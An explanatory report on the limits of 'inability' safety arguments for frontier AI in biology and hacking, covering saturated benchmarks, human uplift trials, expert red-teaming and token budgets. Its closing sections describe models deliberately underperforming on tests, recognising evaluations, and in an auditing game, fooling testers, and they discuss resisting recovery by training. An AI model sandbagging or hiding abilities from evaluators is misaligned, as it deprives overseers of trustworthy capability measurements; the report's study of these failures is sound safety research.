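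On a newer test of laboratory work with human pathogens of biosecurity concern, the thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61%. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions chosen to fit their specialities. All thirteen models also beat the equivalent mark on a test of general molecular biology. If anything, these scores understate what the models can do, because the models had no tools and Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers.

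The inability argument matters more for these models than for any others, because their developers cannot recall the copies or add protections to them later. Reflection AI points out that the tests do not show whether a model would improve anyone's performance in a laboratory. This is a fair reason not to treat the scores as proof that a model is dangerous, but it does not make them evidence that the model is safe.

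### What saturation means

A benchmark is usually called saturated when models get close to the highest possible score. It stops supporting an inability argument earlier, once models score too high for the result to be reassuring. Opus 4.6 answered fewer than half of the VCT questions correctly, so the test still had plenty of room to measure improvement. But the model scored more than twice as high as the experts, so nobody could use the result to argue that it knew too little virology to be dangerous.

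By this measure, the VCT was saturated before SecureBio published any results from it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first language model to beat the median expert. Claude took longer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that it went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

Anthropic applies the same idea by distinguishing "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model scores above the threshold, the test is "no longer useful to rule out the presence of that capability", but the model may still lack it. Rule-in tests are meant to detect the ability, so they set a higher threshold and require reliable performance. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

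A test can lose its value even if nobody changes it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and it has a quiz that 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless models would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. A few years later, models have learned so much biology that 90% of harmless ones pass too. If the developer again starts with a 20% estimate for a new model, that model will very likely pass, and passing will raise the estimate to only 21%, so the developer will learn almost nothing from the result.

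A high score proves little because an attacker needs more than knowledge. The VCT covers standard methods that scientists use every day for good purposes, and SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is. In its February report, Anthropic said it could not turn its scores into an estimate of real risk because it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, and the tests were only substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

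Another objection is that a novice would not know enough to ask the kind of question the VCT contains. SecureBio accepts that this is partly true, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which experts think people are most likely to fail without help. This is reasonable, but only an experiment with real beginners can show how far they would get.

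A saturated test can still show whether models are improving, and a sudden drop in a strong model's score may reveal a broken test or a model that is deliberately underperforming. But the developer can no longer argue that a model is harmless because it lacks knowledge. It has to identify another obstacle that would stop an attacker, such as a lack of laboratory skill, and show that the model does not help people overcome it.

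### Whether harder tests help

Laurent and colleagues responded to saturation by writing a harder version of LAB-Bench, with more than 1,900 tasks that resemble real research more closely. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they often have to find the right paper or database entry first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the old benchmark, depending on the model and the type of task.

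This drop gives developers less room to argue from inability again than it might seem, because much of the new difficulty lies in finding information, not in understanding biology. Models did well when Laurent and colleagues gave them a figure or table directly, and worse when they had to locate it themselves. Web search and other tools raised scores substantially on several kinds of task. Difficulty finding information is a poor basis for a safety argument, because a user could overcome it by giving the model the right document.

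AI has also improved quickly on tests meant to be hard. According to Transformer, AI reached human level within a year on GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions designed to be difficult for AI. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, released in February 2026, has 96 questions requiring rare expertise, and a score of 14% beats the average PhD biologist. By November, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had scored 47.9%.

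One of the most careful recent tests became less able to distinguish between models within two months of its introduction. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop gene therapies, introduced it with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the results for other sequences, and designs new ones that should score well. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Dyno had never published the data, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

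Anthropic set two marks for the RNA task, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human score. On average, Mythos Preview passed the first mark on both prediction and design, but not the second. In June, one of Mythos 5's eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's. Anthropic also added two scoring methods because they better distinguished its latest models. It describes success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, so passing does not by itself show that a model is dangerous.

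A more basic problem is that a harder test usually measures a different capability. As in the cyber template, the argument that a model cannot help novices fails once the model can do the easiest dangerous tasks, even if it still fails questions that defeat most biologists. Harder tests can still support the claim that a model could not help experts create new weapons, which Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers, but they cannot restore the inability argument for CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, and the RNA task is among the tests it uses for CB-2.

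By February 2026, automated tests were already becoming inadequate for ruling out the higher level of capability. Anthropic wanted to rule out that Opus 4.6 could substantially help state weapons programmes, the upper threshold in its policy at the time. Its automated benchmarks for this were "now largely saturated", so it based its conclusion mainly on trials with people and on the judgement of expert testers.

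## Results from trials with people and from expert testers

Few developers reported trials with people while their models were still weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers. It lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic ran this trial before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It hired outside participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten. They had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its extended reasoning and research features, but received no hints on how to use them. Biodefence specialists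 at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

Anthropic measured uplift by dividing a group's average score by the control group's. Its threat analysis suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. A written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, but Anthropic used similar limits for the trial to be cautious.

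The control group scored 25% ± 13%. Sonnet 4 users scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and Opus 4 users scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The threshold was an uplift of 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. Opus 4's score was below the threshold, but its reported range ran from 50% to 76%, so the trial could not show whether its uplift was acceptable. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for its enhanced protections. Sonnet 4's range stopped at 53%, and Anthropic judged that model to be below the threshold.

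The control group's score was also uncertain, which makes both results less certain. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 times. If the figures are 95% intervals, the range is 1.4 to 4.4, and even Sonnet 4's range reaches 3.0. Anthropic had also tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic was still keeping Sonnet 4 under baseline protections in February 2026, so this comparison between small groups mattered for a long time.

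The trial also could only clear a model or leave the question open, because its scoring left too little room to show significant extra risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from every Claude user would have given a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with such risk. The gain would have been 75 percentage points, also short of Anthropic's alternative limit of 80.

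Every participant's plan contained critical failures, meaning mistakes bad enough to defeat it, although Anthropic reports that Claude users made substantially fewer than the control group. The 2.53 is a ratio of the plans' scores, so it does not mean that Opus 4 made a successful attack two and a half times as likely. An inability argument based on the failures instead of the scores would have to account for real attackers, who would have more than two days and could discover some of the mistakes by trying the plan out.

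### The laboratory trial of novices

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial to date. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had involved ten people or fewer. In this one, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience tried to learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

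After all participants took a four-hour course in using language models, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the only instruction they received was in safety. They had goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

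The trial had five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The fifth was measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% interval where reported |
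|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| All three core tasks, statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row gives the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from the models. Only nine people finished, so the estimate is very imprecise. The interval is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

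The trial was too small because its designers had expected far more people to succeed. They predicted that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Outside forecasters also overestimated success, but by less. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose forecasts for the two groups were 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

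Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both analyses suggest that the models helped somewhat. The first is better evidence for an inability argument because it indicates that a multiplier above 2.62 is unlikely.

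That ceiling applies to a single task, but an attack requires a series of tasks. If the models multiplied success on each of three independent tasks by 1.42, they would multiply success on all three by about 2.9. The estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32, which does not show such compounding, but its interval is wide.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report later cited the same figure, a "1.42x uplift" from a study of 2025 models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The study is almost certainly Active Site's, because the number and the age of the models match and Anthropic had co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August, a year after most of the trial's sessions, and by then Anthropic had released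 Mythos 5.

Quoting 1.42 alone overstates its certainty, since the interval also includes no effect and a slight negative effect. Mowshowitz did not find an uplift of that size worrying. He was mainly concerned that AI might enable people to do things they previously could not do at all. A ratio is a poor measure of that, because it is undefined if nobody in the control group succeeds.

### Trials on paper and on a computer

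Novices gain much more from models on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight biology benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

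Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with SecureBio, reports in its summary that the advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task. A long virology exercise was an exception, probably because everyone received a key reference paper. Nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

The best model working alone often outscored the novices who were using models. Some of these novices must have ignored good advice or asked poor questions. Any such trial is harder to use in a safety argument because it measures the model and its user together. If people become better at using models, or hand over more of the work, uplift can rise without any change in the model.

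Amazon tested how well people could plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants had a little relevant education, which in most fields meant at least one college course but no completed degree. Each participant received a weapon type, a target and an attacker's life story, and was asked for a plan capable of causing at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

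One group planned with a conventional search engine, a second planned with the model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This let Gupta and colleagues separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. They count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and meaningfully large, so the lack of confirmation in the other three fields does not show that the model did not help there.

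Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, so part of any improvement over the first day could come from the extra day's work.

Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with models from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. Anthropic's very different result in 2025 is probably due in part to better models, and may also be due to the removal of safeguards and a different way of grading.

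### Uplift trials in the 2026 system cards

In 2026 Anthropic mostly stopped testing beginners and recruited biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In its April trial of Mythos Preview, it gave them 16 working hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric that listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

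The twelve people who used Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The best protocol had two critical failures, and ten of the twelve Mythos Preview users had at least four.

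This result supports an inability argument, since even trained biologists with the model's help fell well short. However, the argument depends on the protocol being a fair test, and the groups were small enough for chance to matter. Ten people in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those with the newer Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists made with its help.

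In a second trial, ten biologists tried to design a plan for a catastrophic biological agent with help from Mythos Preview. The graders found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noted cases where the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

Anthropic changed the design again for Mythos 5 in June. Each of five teams had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a parallel chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Anthropic considered their plans plausible on paper but limited by untested physics and the difficulty of producing a substance at scale.

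What Anthropic called the strongest single sign of CB-2 capability came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic was worried because the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

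Six teams are too few to establish that. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the ranking is compatible with equality, but also with a moderate specialist advantage hidden by bad luck. All six teams used the model, so the exercise did not measure how the generalists would have done without it. The estimate of time saved is also only the graders' opinion. The exercise is still useful as a reason for caution because it directly tests the worry behind CB-2.

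### What expert testers can show

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how much it helped. Deloitte's staff questioned the Claude 4 models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk on some steps toward a weapon, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

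By 2026 Anthropic was recording these impressions as scores. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could offer). A median of 2 or more would count as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

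If twelve experts took part, were a random sample of their profession, and none gave a 4, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of all such experts would. That meets Anthropic's one-third criterion, but one expert in six could still give the model a 4. The actual panel was not a random sample, and each expert explored only some of the possible scenarios, so the real uncertainty is larger. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on two experts.

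Like other capability tests, red-teaming by a small panel of experts is better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Gupta and colleagues note that red-teaming alone also cannot show whether a model would help people in general, because it has no comparison group. Each expert has to guess how well an attacker would have done without the model, which is especially hard for someone who already knows the answers.

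Experts also have knowledge that attackers may lack, which helps them ask precise questions and notice mistakes, so a model may look more useful in a session with an expert than it would be to a novice. Outside their own field, experts may overestimate a model's help because they miss its mistakes. Several of Mythos Preview's testers thought the model helped most where they knew least, and one warned that this might be the reason.

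The written findings are often more informative than the scores. Testers of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 repeatedly found that the models preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, and stated guesses as confidently as established facts. These weaknesses suggest that the models were not yet good substitutes for specialists. Anthropic expects that better supporting software and prompts will fix some of the other weaknesses, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints, so those weaknesses are a poor basis for claims about what users could never achieve.

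### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Once models pass the quizzes, tacit knowledge is the most common remaining reason to think that novices could not make a weapon. This is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by sight that a reaction is ready, along with tricks of the trade that nobody writes down. If laboratory work depends heavily on it, a model that only produces text might correctly answer every question about a virus and still be unable to get a beginner through the procedure. Experts whom Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge matters, but some thought its importance as a barrier was overstated.

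Active Site's trial is the best evidence that laboratory work remains a barrier. The participants had equipment, materials and 156 hours of laboratory time, and half also had models that did very well on biology benchmarks. Only about one in seventeen participants finished the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, as one would expect if beginners needed to see a technique and not just read about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

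Yet the trial also provides some of the best evidence for the other side. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, both of which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor or a model. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols. The pilot found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

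Participants had more trouble with molecular cloning, which requires much analysis. They had to study DNA sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often gave them the wrong ones. A model that made fewer such mistakes could remove part of this obstacle without improving anyone's manual skills. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised biology tools already make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

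So the trial supports the claim that novices with mid-2025 models would usually have failed, but it gives much less support to the claim that tacit knowledge was the reason. This matters to developers because if novices failed because of bad advice from the models, the next release could fix that, whereas a lack of hand skills might keep stopping them for several generations of models. The tests also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

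### Ethics, cost and the pace of new models

No ethics board would let researchers ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Active Site used a harmless virus in its trial, simplified some of the work and had biosecurity experts weigh the risks of publishing the results. A trial testing whether models help expert teams invent new weapons would be harder still. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the Active Site trial points out that it is difficult to recruit expert teams and to define success at new research. Such trials also require stricter oversight.

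The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with the $2.9 million the co-author gives for LAB-Bench and an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. Once built, a benchmark can test each new model cheaply, but a trial needs new participants each time. The co-author considers staffing a bigger obstacle than money, because preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work.

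Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants partway through, so people in the model group did not all receive the same help throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version. This makes the result clearer, but the model may be obsolete by the time people read about it. The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence before researchers announce a new effect (a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05), which would require still larger groups.

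A developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it. The METR author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. The developer would accept some risk between trials and strengthen its protections if the next result was bad. The author acknowledges that this works only if a release can be reversed, which excludes open-weight models.

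## Whether tests show everything a model can do

Automated tests and trials with people show what a model did under conditions its testers chose. A model's score can understate its real ability because of under-elicitation, when the testers do too little to draw that ability out, or sandbagging, when the model deliberately underperforms. Testers can correct under-elicitation by trying harder, but a model that sandbags one test may also sandbag the next.

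When a model scores just below a threshold, a small gap in elicitation can already reverse the conclusion. Sandbagging is a further worry because the threshold can give the model a motive to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which researchers tell a model that it has answered 10 questions correctly, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will lose some of its abilities. The model then has a reason to answer the next question incorrectly. A score slightly below the threshold is also easy to believe, whereas testers would wonder why an otherwise strong model scored close to zero.

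### What larger computing budgets reveal

AI agents use tools to work through tasks in many steps. Many tests stop them after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference in hacking tests, because many models got stuck long before they reached it. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reported that this had changed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

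A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, measures how a model's time horizon changes with the number of tokens it can use. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer had set the danger threshold at a horizon of two hours. This model's horizon is a third of the threshold with the smaller budget and twice the threshold with the larger one. If the horizon grows as a fixed power of the budget, the model crosses the threshold at about 16 million tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, from tests at the smaller budget, that the best models' horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so testing at the smaller budget understates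 the model's horizon by about a year of progress. For a model with a five-minute horizon at the smaller budget, the same sixfold increase would give only half an hour, still far below the threshold.

A fixed limit on computing first hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks. AISI found that the computing a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a developer who tests at the smaller one will also expect models to reach the next threshold later than they will.

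The gain varies widely between fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets on five tests outside cybersecurity. They let each model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and summarised its earlier work when the record grew too long.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
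|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same tests when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a real exception, because all six models stopped improving within the usual small budget. All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

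AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Someone planning a biological attack often can't check a model's answers without laboratory work. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. The second figure is closer to the attacker's situation, but it still overstates the benefit, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, and a user might not know which one to believe.

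So budget limits are a more serious flaw in an inability argument about hacking than in one about biology, but they are also cheap to correct. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its capture-the-flag suite would cost about $3,500. The developer can raise the budget until the score stops rising, and if that happens well below the threshold, the argument is much stronger. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau applies only to one way of running the model, and that different tools might still improve the score.

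Test results can also change between versions of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it. No model had completed that attack before. A developer that tests an early version, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4 in its planning trial, can miss a change like this.

### What attackers can add cheaply

Attackers can also change the model or the software around it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much someone could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They tested a mid-sized open-weight model on 36 exercises from a contest for high-school students, and it solved 58% of them in a single attempt.

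Wei and colleagues tried five improvements:

- giving the model more attempts;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- training it on its own successful solutions;
- having it redesign the software that organises its work.

Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising success within the budget by more than 40% of its starting value, to at least 81%. Training on only 33 successful solutions also helped, including on exercises the model had not seen. None of the methods needed a stronger model or outside expertise. Wei and colleagues looked at seven earlier sets of tests, including those for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none had tried the last three methods.

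Part of the gain comes from extra attempts, because the starting figure is the success rate on a single attempt and the final figure counts success on any of several. This comparison is fair when a hacker can copy the target and practise in private, but it overstates the risk when the target locks attackers out after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found less room for improvement in that second case.

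In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. The later results on computing budgets support that conclusion for models that are good at hacking.

### Whether models recognise tests

A model could deliberately underperform in tests and still help real users, but only if it can distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models make this distinction. They collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

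The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Smaller open models are worse at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best of them reached 0.714, below the 0.819 people scored in an earlier study, and the smallest did little better than guessing. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

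Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on models' awareness of being tested, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but a model that hides its hacking ability might also hide its ability to recognise tests. Spontaneous remarks about being tested give a lower limit. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming.

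Models also mistake real use for testing. In a side experiment by Li and colleagues, six models labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. A model that deliberately underperformed whenever it classified a session as a test would therefore give many paying users poor results, and its developer would have reason to investigate.

Recognising a test does not necessarily lower a model's capability score. Li and colleagues review experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Those experiments concern what a model tends to do, such as whether it misbehaves, rather than how well it can solve a biology problem. Awareness might even raise a capability score if the model uses it to cheat. Li and colleagues did not measure any effect on scores, and they list whether models act on this recognition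 without a prompt as an open problem.

### A contest between testers and sandbagging models

In 2024, researchers studying sandbagging built "password-locked" models, which they trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password reveals how much ability the model is hiding, so researchers can use it to check whether a detection method works. The early models were fairly easy to unlock with further training. Later experimenters made the hiding harder to detect.

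*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams with members from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two of them, named Cedar and Oak, deliberately underperformed. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. The other team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose. It first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes, which are used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models.

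| Model | What it did | Testers' suspicion before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the testers judged one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak but wrongly accused all three honest models, and they recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. After training, they judged two correctly, catching Cedar but missing Oak and still accusing two honest models. Random guessing would have done slightly better on average. The testers probably exaggerated their suspicions because the rules required at least 90% confidence to score a win, but that does not explain why they trusted Cedar.

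Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to copy the answers of a much smaller model. It made the ordinary mistakes of a weak model, so nothing in its answers looked deliberate. The testers made the opposite error with Yew, a disguised copy of the weak model they were using as their honest reference. They found its failures suspicious because they expected it to be more capable.

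Probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the testers did not trust them enough to act on them. One of the odd habits, an overuse of double negatives, also triggered the probes in an honest model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that later work found such probes to vary between models and to generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

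The contest had only five models and one team of testers, so it cannot establish a general detection rate. In an easier practice round, the testers caught one of the two models that held back and wrongly flagged none of the others. The final round was close to the worst case, in which a developer trains a model to fool evaluators.

### Training as a remedy

Testers do not have to detect sandbagging if they can make a model show its full ability. Taylor and colleagues found that repeatedly training Cedar and Oak on one correct worked example from a test fully restored both models' performance on that test. The testers had failed to detect that Oak was sandbagging because they ran out of time to train it on a hacking task. When the researchers later trained it on that task, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

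Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so the training must have improved the model as well as revealing what it had hidden. Training sometimes improved honest models too, and Baobab's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose by 10 points. A higher score after training therefore does not show that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for an inability argument, which depends on what an attacker could get the model to do. If training on a single example lifts an honest model over a threshold, anyone able to train that model could do the same.

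However, the example has to come from the right task. Examples from other tests did not reliably expose a model that held back on only one, and training the models not to refuse requests did not help at all. This limits the method because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can write examples for abilities beyond human skill or for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Experts could write worked examples for the known weapons that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers, but doing so for the novel weapons under CB-2 would be much harder.

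Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, but it does need the model to make some good attempts. The model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. If no attempt is good, there is nothing to strengthen. To test this weakness, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained an open model to underperform on biology and coding tests, then tried to recover its ability with reinforcement learning.

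Training raised the scores of some versions but not others. On a multiple-choice biology test, a version that tried to pick wrong answers improved from 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing, to more than 50%. Another, which followed a fixed rule for choosing its answers, did not improve. A third underperformed only when a label marked the question as a test, and its accuracy on those questions fell during training even though the training rewarded correct answers. On a coding test, a strongly trained version's score also stayed low.

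Training on worked examples again succeeded where reinforcement learning had failed, taking ten steps on the biology test and about 100 on the coding test. A separate AI model that read the answers could also reliably tell the underperforming versions from models that were simply weak. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, since their models had learned to underperform through narrow training and reasoned openly about doing so.

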